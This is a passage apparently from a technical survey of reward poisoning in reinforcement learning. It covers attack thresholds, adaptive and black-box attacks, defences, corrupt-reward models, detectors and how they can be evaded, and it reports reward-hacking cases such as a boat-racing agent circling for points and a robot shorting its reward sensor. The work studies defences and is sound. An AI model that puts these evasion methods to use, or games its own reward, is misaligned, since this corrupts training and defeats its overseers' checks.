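If γ = 0.9 and every gap equals 1, the learner is safe below 0.05 and the attack works above 0.95. With the same gaps and γ = 0.99, these limits are 0.005 and 0.995. At γ = 0, when only the immediate reward counts, both limits are 0.5.

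The theorems don't settle what happens between the two limits, because the answer depends on the environment. Suppose two actions lead into two long, separate corridors. An attacker can raise every reward in one corridor and lower every reward in the other. These small changes add up over the whole future, so a B slightly above 0.05 may be enough to change the order of the two actions. If both actions lead to the same next state, they have the same future, so a fixed set of false rewards can change their order only through the immediate rewards, which requires a B above 0.5.

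Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps as a defence. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the thresholds tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker's limit stays the same. If the attacker can change a reward by 10% of its range, that limit also rises tenfold and the learner gains no protection.

### The five-state chain

In the chain from the first section, the learner starts next to the goal and should always move right. The attacker wants it to keep walking into the wall in the leftmost state and move right everywhere else.

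With γ = 0.9, the final step is worth 0.9, the reward of 1 minus the 0.1 penalty for moving. Working backwards gives values of 0.71, 0.54 and 0.385 for the other states. Walking into the wall in the left-most state incurs the 0.1 penalty and delays the learner by one step, so its value is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.385 = 0.247. This is only about 0.139 less than the value of moving right, because the learner can undo the mistake on its next move. The attack cannot succeed with B below 0.0069 and must eventually succeed with B above 0.132.

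Zhang and colleagues measured each attack by the number of steps, out of 100,000, in which the learner's table did not match the target policy. The attack constructed above averaged 9,430 such steps with B = 0.2. With B = 0.1, the count was also far below 100,000 for every attack they tested, including those described below, so the upper threshold is not tight.

By calculation, a fixed set of false rewards can work in this small environment only if B exceeds about 0.103. The attacker adds B whenever the learner hits the wall and subtracts B from each of the four moves to the goal, which makes the wall the better choice above that threshold. The fixed attacks at B = 0.1 therefore probably succeeded only for the length of the experiment. The learner visits the left-most state so rarely that a false entry there can last a long time.

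### Attacks that watch the table

The attack above is fixed, meaning that each change depends only on the state, the action and the next state. It is slow because the learner has to reach the left-most state before the false rewards there can affect it. A learner that prefers to move right and takes a random action 10% of the time moves left with probability 0.05. Zhang and colleagues' recursion for this case implies that it needs about 8,000 steps on average to reach the left-most state. Each further state in the chain multiplies this time by about 19. A fixed attack can't speed this up by making every leftward move attractive, because the learner would then never adopt the rest of the target policy.

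An adaptive attack also uses the learner's current table. Zhang and colleagues' version first steers the learner to the left-most state, teaches it to walk into the wall there, and then teaches it to move right in the other states. It uses the table to calculate each reward change so that one update moves the value of the latest action above or below the values of the other actions. With B = 1, the attack took an average of 30.4 steps on the chain.

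The number of steps in which the table disagrees with the target is on average at most

k·S·A·H/(1−p) + A/(1−p) · (A/p)^k · D

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, k is the number of states in which the attacker demands a particular action, H is the longest episode length, and p is the probability of a random action. D is the longest expected travel time between any two states, taking the quickest route but with random actions on the way. In grid worlds, D grows no faster than the square of S, so the whole bound is polynomial if H grows no faster than S and k grows no faster than log S. With two actions and p = 0.1, each extra target state multiplies the second term by 20. The bound is therefore not polynomial for an attacker who wants to dictate the action in every state.

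The bound also requires B to be large enough that the attacker never has to reduce a change to stay within it. Adding δ to a reward moves the Q-table entry by only η·δ, where η is the step size. Zhang and colleagues' experiments kept η at 0.9, which makes this attack easy. With η = 0.01, closing a difference of 0.1 in one update would require changing the reward by 10.

Zhang and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on chains of 3 to 12 states, giving both the same generous limit of B = 2. The cost of the best fixed attack they found grew exponentially with the length of the chain, while the cost of the adaptive attack grew linearly. At B = 0.1 on the original chain, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones. Watching the table therefore helps the attacker mainly when it can also make fairly large changes.

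Choosing the changes is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the learner's Q-table as part of the state. Zhang and colleagues applied TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, to it. TD3 alone never made the learner adopt all the target actions, probably because it failed to find the rarely visited states. When it started from the hand-designed attack, it reduced the number of steps needed on the chain to 13 at B = 1, and roughly halved the time needed for one of two targets on a 10 × 10 grid. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* later showed that choosing attacks on states, observations and actions can also be treated as a reinforcement learning problem.

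### Attacking deep learners from outside

A deep reinforcement learning system replaces the table with a neural network. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach on one, a deep Q-network trained to balance a pole on a cart. Their learned attack degraded the network's performance much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward did. But the attacker still observed the learner's internal state, and the researchers had to freeze all but the last layer of the network to keep that state manageable.

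Xu and Singh (2023) removed the need for this access in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm, the network, the reward function or how the environment works. It has a target policy and sees each state, action and reward as they occur. When the learner's action differs from the target action, the attacker lowers the reward by an amount that grows with the distance between the two, up to a maximum of B. Otherwise it leaves the reward unchanged. Xu and Singh call this the adaptive target attack, but it is fixed in Zhang and colleagues' sense, because the penalty doesn't depend on what the learner has learned.

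As in the oracle attack on bandits, a large enough penalty makes the target policy optimal, and a competent learner then finds it. Xu and Singh's theorem assumes the learner is competent and doesn't prove this for any particular algorithm, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

The following results are from simulated control tasks. The distance is 0 if the learner always takes the target action and 1 if its action is always as far from the target as possible. An "expert" target is a policy that performs well at the original task, and a "medium" target is one that performs moderately well.

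| Task and learning algorithm | Target | B | Distance without attack | Distance under attack | Average change per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot, double DQN | Random | 5 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | Expert | 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Expert | 20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Medium | 30 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9.9 |

The attack brought the learner closer to the target in every case, though much less on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, than on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. Xu and Singh describe the budgets as limited, but the changes are small only on average. In CartPole, the uncorrupted reward is +1 per step, so B = 5 lets the attacker change a reward by five times its size.

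In other experiments, Xu and Singh stopped the attack once it had used up a fixed total budget. Learners that had adopted the target policy kept to it for a long time because they seldom tried the actions that would have shown them the true rewards. Another attack, which also rewarded the target actions, used up its budget early, and the learner recovered sooner.

Later work extended these attacks to other kinds of deep learner. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the Policy Contrast Attack, a black-box attack on deep learners that train on stored data. *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers transformers that learn a new task from the rewards in their input, without changing their weights. An attacker can poison those rewards after training, so the paper proposes a training method that prepares the model for such attacks.

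Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues developed a test that predicts whether an attack can succeed with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than the length of the run. It applies to linear environments, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of features. The test looks for false weights that leave the target policy's rewards unchanged but make every other action worse. Such weights may not exist, because actions share features and an attacker can't always lower one action's reward without affecting others, as it could in a table. For example, if a rival action's features are the average of those of two target actions, its reward must be the average of theirs, so the attacker can't lower it while leaving theirs unchanged. Some environments are therefore robust even if the learner has no defence.

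Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the test on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. For each task, they used 100 approximations that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. The attack steered the learner to the target policy in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable cases and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. The approximations vary between training runs, and the same task can be classed as vulnerable in one run and robust in another, so a robust result doesn't guarantee that the original task is robust.

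### Working backwards from stored rewards

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a defence for learners that train on stored data. The defence needs no limit on B or C. They assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by the square root of the sum of squared changes, that gives the target policy a lead of at least m over every other deterministic policy.

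Suppose the chatbot's true averages are 0.6 for compliments and 0.5 for plain greetings, and the attacker wants the greeting to lead by 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this is to lower the compliment to 0.5 and raise the greeting to 0.6. The learner sees only these false averages. But if it is also given that the attacker made the smallest change needed for a lead of m = 0.1, it can infer that the true averages are 0.5 + x for the compliment and 0.6 − x for the greeting, for some x of zero or more.

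The learner then chooses the policy with the best worst case over all possible x. If it uses compliments with probability q, its true average is

0.6 − 0.1q + x(2q − 1)

If q is below one half, a large x makes this arbitrarily bad. If q is at least one half, the worst case is x = 0, and the result is best at q = 1/2. The learner therefore uses each opener half the time and earns a true average of 0.55. It would have earned 0.5 by treating the data as accurate and 0.6 if it had been given the true rewards.

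With more actions, an attacker that changes rewards as little as possible lowers the other actions only until they are exactly m below the target, so the actions at exactly that distance are the ones it may have lowered. In one of Banihashem and colleagues' examples, with seven actions in a single state, two actions tie for second place behind the target, and one of them is the true best action. The defence chooses the target and each of the tied actions with probability 1/3. With several states, the learner also has to account for how each action affects later states, but the calculation is still a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

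If the assumption holds and the learner knows m or an upper limit on it, the defence policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. In a four-state example, the best policy had a true score of 0.34, the defence policy 0.03 and the attacker's target policy −0.42.

The defence looks weaker when compared with the best policy. In environments where actions don't affect the next state, it cuts the attacker's damage to about half, plus a term that depends on m. Banihashem and colleagues proved that no defence can guarantee a smaller fraction. Where actions do affect later states, the defence can do worse than the target policy for some true rewards that fit the data.

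### When the attacker is not thrifty

If nobody tampered with the chatbot's data and the greeting really does average 0.6, the defence still uses compliments half the time and loses 0.05 per conversation. To avoid this, the learner can set an upper limit on the m it treats as suspicious and accept any larger lead as genuine. But an attacker can exceed that limit. If the limit is 0.2 and the attacker gives the greeting a lead of 0.3, the defence returns the target policy. Creating that lead in the chatbot example requires changing each average by 0.2 instead of 0.1.

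An attacker can also use a decoy. Suppose the chatbot has a third opener, a joke with a true average of 0.4. The attacker raises the greeting's observed average to 0.6 and the joke's to 0.5, and lowers the compliment's to 0.3. The defence now treats the joke as the possible wronged action and divides the chatbot's conversations between the joke and the greeting. The chatbot's true average is then 0.45, below both the 0.5 it would have earned with no defence and the 0.55 that the guarantee would promise. The defence assumes that an attacker changes the rewards no more than it needs to, and this attacker changes them more.

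Banihashem and colleagues tested a milder failure by adding random noise to the rewards in two small environments. The defence still beat the target policy, but noise added after the attack did more harm than noise added before it, because the later noise broke the exact ties used to identify suspect actions. Accepting approximate ties helped with noisy data, but without noise it could lower the score by wrongly treating some actions as suspect.

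Whether the defence works depends on how the attacker measures the size of its changes. In the journal version, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) show that the defence also works if the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes. If the attacker instead minimises the largest single change, the quantity that B limits, then for some poisoned rewards no policy has any worst-case guarantee. If the learner knows nothing about how the attacker measures its changes, this is true of all poisoned rewards.

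An attacker who knows the defence can choose m in response to the learner's limit. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats this as a game repeated over T rounds. In each round, the defender chooses its defence setting using Exp3, the bandit algorithm for adversarial rewards from the previous section. Its regret, which is its extra loss compared with the best single setting in hindsight, grows only as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so over 10,000 rounds it is of order 100. The defender will still perform badly if every available setting performs badly against the attacker.

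## When corruption can be detected at all: the corrupt-reward Markov decision process

Every guarantee so far depends on some restriction: a limit on each change, a limit on the total, a secure channel for checking rewards, or an attacker who changes no more than necessary. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved that without any restriction a learner can do no better than guess, and then looked for assumptions under which it can learn.

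### True and observed rewards

Their model, the corrupt-reward Markov decision process, gives each state s two rewards between 0 and 1. The true reward r(s) is what the designers want the learner to maximise. The observed reward r̂(s) is the number the learner receives. A corruption function φ connects the two:

r̂(s) = φ_s(r(s))

In an honest state, φ_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. There, φ_s turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1. In another example, from a real experiment with a boat-racing game, the learner found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It got a high score but lost every race, so its regret in true reward was large.

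The corruption in the robot and boat examples is a property of the state, and no adversary caused it. The results still matter for security because they concern the worst case. If a guarantee holds for every corruption function that affects at most f states, it also holds for the one an adversary controlling those states would choose, even if the adversary knows the learner's algorithm.

The model restricts the adversary to a fixed corruption function, so a state produces the same false reward on every visit. Everitt and colleagues left corruption that changes over time as an open question. Their guarantees therefore don't automatically cover an attacker who watches the Q-table and adjusts, like the one in the previous section. But their impossibility results carry over, since an attacker with more freedom can also choose a fixed corruption function.

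### The mirror world

The no-free-lunch theorem states that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any learner's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any learner could have.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. The mirror world has the same states and the same transitions between them, but the true reward of each state is 1 − r(s). Its corruption function reverses the reward again before applying the original corruption, so it turns x into φ_s(1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror world is therefore

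φ_s(1 − (1 − r(s))) = φ_s(r(s))

which is the observed reward in the original world. The learner gets the same observations in both worlds, so it also behaves in the same way in both. If it earns an average total of G over t steps in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror world.

Let M be the highest total that any policy can earn in the original world and m the lowest. The best policy in the mirror world earns t − m. The learner's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. The two regrets add up to M − m, the regret of the worst policy in the original world, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing as the original world the one where the worst policy's regret is largest completes the proof.

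For example, suppose the robot has 1,000 steps to divide between the shower and the kitchen, and it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. The shower is better if the sensor works, but the kitchen is better if the sensor reverses every reward. A robot that spends all its time in the shower has a regret of 0 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. If it divides its time equally, its regret is 500 in both cases, and no strategy has a better worst case. More experience doesn't help, because the robot would observe the same rewards in either case.

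Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply this argument to language models trained with a verifier. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and may accept some wrong ones. The training record contains the prompts, the answers, the verifier's decisions and anything computed from them, none of which depends on which accepted answers are correct. A monitor that uses only the record therefore raises the alarm just as often when every accepted answer is correct as when some are wrong. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without sacrificing correct ones. If the correct and wrong answers among those accepted were swapped, the record would stay the same, so a correction that had suppressed the wrong answers would now suppress the correct ones.

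Both results treat every pattern of errors as possible, which is rarely reasonable. If a model is supposed to infer a general rule but lists the label of each example instead, a human reader can see that it has cheated, because the reader knows things about the task that the verifier's decisions don't contain. The robot's designers may also know that most of its sensors work. If no rewards are corrupt in the original world, its mirror image has a false reward in every state whose true reward isn't exactly 0.5, so even a loose limit on the number of corrupt states usually rules out the mirror image.

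### Two corrupt states can be enough

Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most f states are corrupt. The designers may also know that certain states are safe, such as the laboratory where they test the robot. Everitt and colleagues considered limiting the size of each change instead, as B does, but this would exclude all their examples, in which a state with a very high observed reward can have a true reward near zero.

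They also make the environment easy. The learner can reach any state and stay there. Good states are common among those that may be corrupt. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of these states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

Even then, a careful Bayesian learner can fail almost completely. It starts with a probability for every possible world and updates these probabilities as it observes rewards. It then maximises the expected true reward, using the observed rewards only as evidence.

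A learner might face ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, where at most two states are corrupt. After visiting them all, it settles on the state with the highest expected true reward, say the one where it observes 1. But the same observations would occur in a world where this state has a true reward of 0.1 and the state where it observes 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, so the learner can't rule it out. It would make the same choice there and earn 0.1 per step instead of 1.

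Distrusting the highest reward doesn't solve the problem, because if the learner prefers the state where it observes 0.9, that state is the bad one in another possible world. With S states, the average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/S. For 100 states this is 0.99, even though 98 of the observed rewards are correct.

A Bayesian could reply that such worlds are improbable and that a learner with accurate initial probabilities does well on average. This is a good reply if the errors are accidents unrelated to the learner's preferences, but an adversary who knows those preferences can put the false reward where the learner will go. Accidents can have the same effect, because a learner that searches for high rewards is likely to find the places where an error inflates them.

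### Observing one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner can observe a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no other observation to check an inflated reward against. To fix this, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the learner can observe one state's reward while in another. At each step in state s, it receives a reward observation for a randomly chosen state s′, or a blank if s′ isn't observable from s.

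Corruption now depends on where the learner makes the observation. The robot's sensor may give false readings for everything it observes while in the shower, but in the kitchen the robot can ask a person what standing in the shower is worth, and so observe the shower's reward from another state.

If at most f observers are corrupt, the learner can find the true reward of a state under either of two conditions:

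- At least one observer is known to be safe. The learner uses that observer's report.
- There are more than 2f observers. At most f reports are wrong, so at least f + 1 are right. The correct reports all give the same value, which therefore has a majority.

Once the learner knows every true reward, it faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Everitt and colleagues proved that, if every state meets one of these conditions, the same Bayesian learner's average regret per step falls to zero in the long run.

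The proof uses a random walk to collect the observations, which takes an expected time of at most 4·D·A^(2D)·S³ steps, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and D the longest expected travel time between two states. For a grid of 25 tiles with five actions and D = 8, this is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. A learner that planned its route would need far fewer, so the bound shows only that the time is finite.

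### Certifying a reward and correcting it

The case f = 1 can be worked out by hand. The true reward is either 0 or 1, and at most one observer is corrupt.

| Observers | Reports | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | The true reward is 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | One observer is corrupt, and the true reward remains unknown |
| 3 | 1, 1 and 1 | The true reward is 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 and 0 | The true reward is 1, and the third observer is corrupt |

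If at most one observer is corrupt, two matching reports of a reward must be correct. If the two reports differ, the learner knows that one is false but can't tell which. A third observer resolves this, because its report will always match the correct one.

If f + 1 reports match, they certify a value, since at least one must come from an honest observer. A learner with only f + 1 observers never certifies a false value, but a single corrupt observer can stop it from certifying anything. With 2f + 1 observers, the f + 1 honest ones are enough to certify the true value whatever the others report. This holds even if an adversary changes the false reports on every visit, so the majority argument doesn't depend on a fixed corruption function.

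The learner sometimes needs fewer observers if it uses what it has learned elsewhere. Suppose f = 1, and observers A and B disagree about the shower. If A also disagrees with B and a third observer about the garage, A must be corrupt, so B's report about the shower is correct.

These numbers apply when one trusted learner receives all the reports and honest reports match exactly. Sources that must agree among themselves generally need 3f + 1 participants, as a later section explains. Noisy rewards require other methods, such as trimmed averages.

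The observers must also not share a source of error, because if they all rely on the same faulty sensor, all of them may be corrupt at once. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for reward models that score each of a language model's answers twice, once as the training system receives it and once after it is converted to standard text. A gap between the two scores can reveal an attack, but an attack that shifts both scores by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged. Any test based on the gap then has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to at least 100%, which is no better than chance.

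### Where independent observations come from

Everitt and colleagues compared several ways to supply observations about other states. A human can evaluate recordings of the robot's behaviour in the laboratory, which provides a safe observer. Stories about what people value can describe almost any situation, and the learner can encounter them in many different states, so there may be more than 2f observers.

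Watching a human act is less reliable, because the human's actions mostly provide information about nearby states. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, whenever the learner and the human are both in state 2, the learner sees the human trying to stay. The human may prefer state 2, or the learner may misperceive actions in state 2 and the human is trying to leave. Both explanations predict the same movements between the states, and state 1 provides no evidence either way. If the learner considers correct perception more likely, it will stay in state 2 forever, even if the human wants the opposite.

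*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) uses a related idea. Its learner gets feedback on an action that it samples separately from the action it takes.

A safe observation still has to be interpreted correctly. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested this with language models in a simple game. One of two buttons pays a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After four rounds, the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped, or the scorekeeper has started to report the opposite of every result. The reports are the same in both cases, but under the rules a scorekeeper who starts lying continues to lie. One independently verified result from a later round is therefore enough to show which change occurred.

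Given such a result, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 caught every lying scorekeeper, but it called an honest scorekeeper a liar in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed and in 58% of the cases where the buttons had swapped. The 38% is the stronger finding, because the model made no mistakes on those histories when the prompt stated the answer, whereas it sometimes failed on the swapped cases even then. The models in this study are old by current standards and had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the error rates may not apply to newer systems that can reason first. The errors still show that a learner can reach the wrong conclusion even with decisive evidence.

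### Choosing at random among good states

When no independent observations are available, the learner can make itself harder to exploit by choosing at random among states whose observed reward is high enough. Everitt and colleagues adapted this idea, called quantilisation, from work by Jessica Taylor. The learner visits every state, then picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

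In the easy environments described above, at least (1 − δ)·S states have a true reward of δ or more. By faking high rewards, the corrupt states can add at most f bad ones to the list. The learner therefore picks a bad state with probability at most f/((1 − δ)·S), and otherwise earns at least δ per step. Its average true reward is at least

δ · (1 − f/((1 − δ)·S))

This is highest at δ = 1 − √(f/S), which limits the average regret per step to

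1 − (1 − √(f/S))²

With 2 corrupt states out of 100, the limit is 0.26, whereas the Bayesian learner can reach 0.99. The limit falls to 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt and rises to 0.53 if 10% are.

As with bandits, random choice helps only against an adversary. If the corrupt states were themselves random, quantilisation would offer no advantage.

The learner also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment with two states and many actions, where only one action leads to the uncorrupted state. The others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A learner that sometimes takes random actions, like ε-greedy, will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state. A quantilising learner chooses randomly between the two states, so it picks the uncorrupted state half the time.

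Everitt and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The table lists the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Softmax is a variant of Q-learning that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher Q-values.

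| Learner | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising learner did much better on average, but its results varied widely between runs because it earned almost no true reward when it randomly selected the corrupt tile.

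The list contains the same tiles for all three values of δ, the goal tiles and the corrupt tile, so choosing uniformly from it should earn about 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results with two and four goal tiles roughly match these figures. With one goal tile, the average was well below 0.45 for two of the three values of δ, and Everitt and colleagues don't explain why. The regret bound doesn't apply to any of these grids, because good tiles are too rare.

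Most real tasks also don't let a learner earn a high reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues extended quantilisation to policies that collect rewards from several states, but the guarantee is often weak, and they describe the method as unsuitable for practical use.

Work on language models uses similar ideas for systems that generate several answers and return the one a reward model scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that selecting harder for the score can eventually lower the true reward, and proposes hedging between a high score and the model's ordinary behaviour. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a randomised choice among the answers. If the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution, this choice keeps the average error in the chosen answer's score finite as the number of answers grows, whereas always taking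 the highest score lets that error grow without limit.

### Detecting spikes

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) shows how to detect corruption without extra observations by assuming that similar states have similar true rewards. The designer supplies a distance between states, and the true rewards of two states can differ by at most that distance. If the observed rewards of two states differ by more, the pair is a violation, and at least one of the rewards must be false.

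To tell which state is corrupt, Mancuso and colleagues assume that corruption is "spiky". They give each state a violation score, which is either the number of its violations or their total size. Corruption is spiky if every corrupt state's score, based only on its violations with honest states, is higher than any honest state's score based on its violations with all states.

The detector calculates each state's score and sorts the states from highest to lowest. It then goes down the list and compares each state with those it hasn't yet marked as corrupt. If it finds a violation, it marks the state and continues; otherwise it stops. Under the assumption about spikes, all the corrupt states are at the top of the list. Once the detector has marked them, only honest states remain, and these have no violations among themselves.

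Consider five states in a row, spaced 1 apart, with true rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the observed reward of the middle state is 9, that state violates the limit with all four others, while each of the others has just one violation. The detector marks the middle state and stops. The true reward of the middle state must be 3, because it can differ by at most 1 from the rewards of its neighbours, which are 2 and 4.

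Sometimes the neighbours only narrow a corrupt state's true reward to a range. Mancuso and colleagues train the learner on the lowest value in that range, which discourages it from visiting corrupt states unless nearby rewards justify it. They proved that the learner finds an optimal policy if at least one optimal policy avoids every corrupt state. A version for live learning checks one batch of experience at a time, but it requires the assumption about spikes to hold within every sequence of states the learner might visit.

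They tested the live version on two grids of 25 tiles, using PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. True rewards rose from 6 near the start to 10 at the goal, but a few corrupt tiles had an observed reward of 11 and a true reward of 6. Without the detector, PPO went to a corrupt corner and earned a total true reward of 48 per episode. With the detector, it earned 64, the same as when it trained on the true rewards, but needed about twice as many episodes.

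In the second grid, two corrupt tiles lay on the best route to the goal, which violates the proof's condition. The success there suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary, but the published figures are inconsistent. They list a true reward of 6 for these two tiles, next to tiles worth 8 and 9. This violates the limit on true rewards, and with those values no eight-step route could earn 64. A true reward of 8 would fit both the limit and the reported total.

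An adversary who knows the distance function can evade the detector with small changes. If five neighbouring states all have a true reward of 3, raising one state's reward to 4 causes no violation. The adversary can also raise the rewards across a whole region, tapering the increase gradually at its edge.

Corruption can go undetected even when the false region has a sharp edge, if the region is large. Suppose the true reward is 0 in all five states and the adversary raises three adjacent ones at one end of the row to 10. Each honest state now has three violations, and each corrupt state has two. The detector marks both honest states, finds no violations among the remaining three and accepts their false rewards. Neighbouring states are in effect observers of each other, so a corrupt majority can outvote the honest states here too.

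*Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) uses the same kind of smoothness for bandits with a continuous range of arms. It limits the total corruption C instead of requiring spikes, so small changes and raised regions count toward that limit. For a fixed C, its algorithms' regret grows more slowly than the length of the run, even if the learner doesn't know C.

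## Q-learning that filters out a corrupted fraction of rewards

In Everitt and colleagues' model, a corrupt state gives the same false reward on every visit, so a learner gains nothing by revisiting it. If the adversary can corrupt only some of the visits, the learner can compare rewards from the same state and action over time. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) studies an adversary that replaces a fraction ε of the rewards with numbers of any size. Neither the thresholds for small changes nor the bandit guarantees help here, because the size limit B is infinite and the total corruption C grows with the length of the run.

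This contamination model has two versions. In Huber contamination, the learner receives a corrupted reward at each step with a fixed probability, independently of the other steps. The adversary can base the corrupted reward on everything that has happened so far, but it can't choose which steps to corrupt. In strong contamination, the adversary sees the uncorrupted rewards and chooses which steps to corrupt, as long as they never exceed a fraction ε of the steps so far. With ε = 5%, it can't corrupt a reward before step 20.

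### Averages that survive forgeries

Suppose a learner has ten rewards for one action, eight equal to 1 and two forged at −1,000. Their average is −199.2. Even one forged reward can move a plain average to any value if there is no limit on its size.

The median, the middle value after sorting, is still 1. The trimmed mean is also 1 if the learner drops the two highest and two lowest rewards and averages the other six. If it drops only one from each end, a forged reward stays in the average and the result is −124.1. The learner therefore needs some idea of how many forgeries to expect.

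The median doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't estimate the average. If each reply to the chatbot counts as +1 or −1 and the two openers average 0.6 and 0.5, both medians are 1 because most users thank the chatbot for either opener. A learner that relied on medians couldn't tell the openers apart even without an adversary.

No estimator can limit the error once the adversary controls half the data. If five of ten rewards are 1 and five are −1,000, the true reward could be 1 with five forgeries at −1,000, or −1,000 with five forgeries at 1. The learner can't tell the two cases apart, so any estimate is off by at least 500 in one of them. The adversary can make the error as large as it likes by choosing a more extreme value.

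If the corrupted fraction is below one half and honest rewards have no noise, the learner can recover the true reward exactly. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, point out that the honest observations are then identical and make up the majority after enough visits, so their median equals the true reward. Noisy rewards are harder to filter because an honest outlier can look just like a corrupted reward.

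### How far ordinary Q-learning can be wrong

Ordinary Q-learning in effect takes plain averages of rewards, so it fails in the same way. Maity and Mitra proved that, under Huber contamination with a fixed distribution of forged rewards, it converges to the Q-table that would be correct if each average reward were (1 − ε) times the honest average plus ε times the forged one.

In their example, the learner chooses between left, with a reward of 1, and right, with a reward of −1. Both actions have the same future value. With probability 1%, the adversary replaces the reward for left with −x and the reward for right with x. The average rewards become 0.99 − 0.01x for left and −0.99 + 0.01x for right, so x = 199 swaps the two original rewards. With x = 100,199, the averages are −1,001 and 1,001, and both table entries are off by 1,002. The adversary can choose any x, so the error has no limit,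 however small the corruption probability ε is.

### Storing rewards and rejecting extremes

Maity and Mitra's robust version keeps a list of all past rewards for each state and action. When a new reward arrives, the learner adds it to the list and uses the trimmed mean of the whole list in the Q-learning update, instead of the new reward alone. A forged reward then affects the Q-table only as one entry in a long list.

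The trimmed mean comes from work by Lugosi and Mendelson. It splits the list in half and uses one half to set a low and a high cut-off. In the other half, it moves every value beyond a cut-off to that cut-off, then takes the average. The share of values beyond each cut-off is 8ε plus a margin that shrinks as the list grows. For ε = 1% and a long list, the cut-offs are near the 8th and 92nd percentiles. Even if all the forgeries fall in the half that sets the cut-offs, they make up only 2% of it, so they can't push a cut-off outside the range of honest rewards. The two cut-offs meet at ε = 1/16, and the 2024 guarantee requires ε to be below 1/16.

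The trimmed mean can still fail by chance. Under Huber contamination with ε = 1%, the probability that at least two of the first four rewards in a list are forged is about 0.06%, and a large table has many lists. One such failure could make a table entry arbitrarily inaccurate. The 2024 algorithm therefore also clips each estimate to within a set distance of zero, and this distance shrinks as data accumulate.

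This algorithm needs a simulator that supplies a fresh reward and next state for every state-action pair in every round. According to Maity and Mitra, a 2025 paper by the same researchers dealt with the easier task of estimating the value of a fixed policy. Their 2026 algorithm learns the best policy from one state-action pair per step.

Some pairs then come up rarely. Let λ be the share of steps that the rarest pair receives. The learner waits until every list is probably long enough, and uses 0 in place of every reward until then. With ten pairs, λ = 1%, a million steps and an allowed failure probability of 1%, the wait is about 132,000 steps. After that, the learner replaces an estimate with 0 if its absolute value at step t exceeds

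c·σ·(√(4·log(8/δ₁)/(3λt)) + √ε) + m

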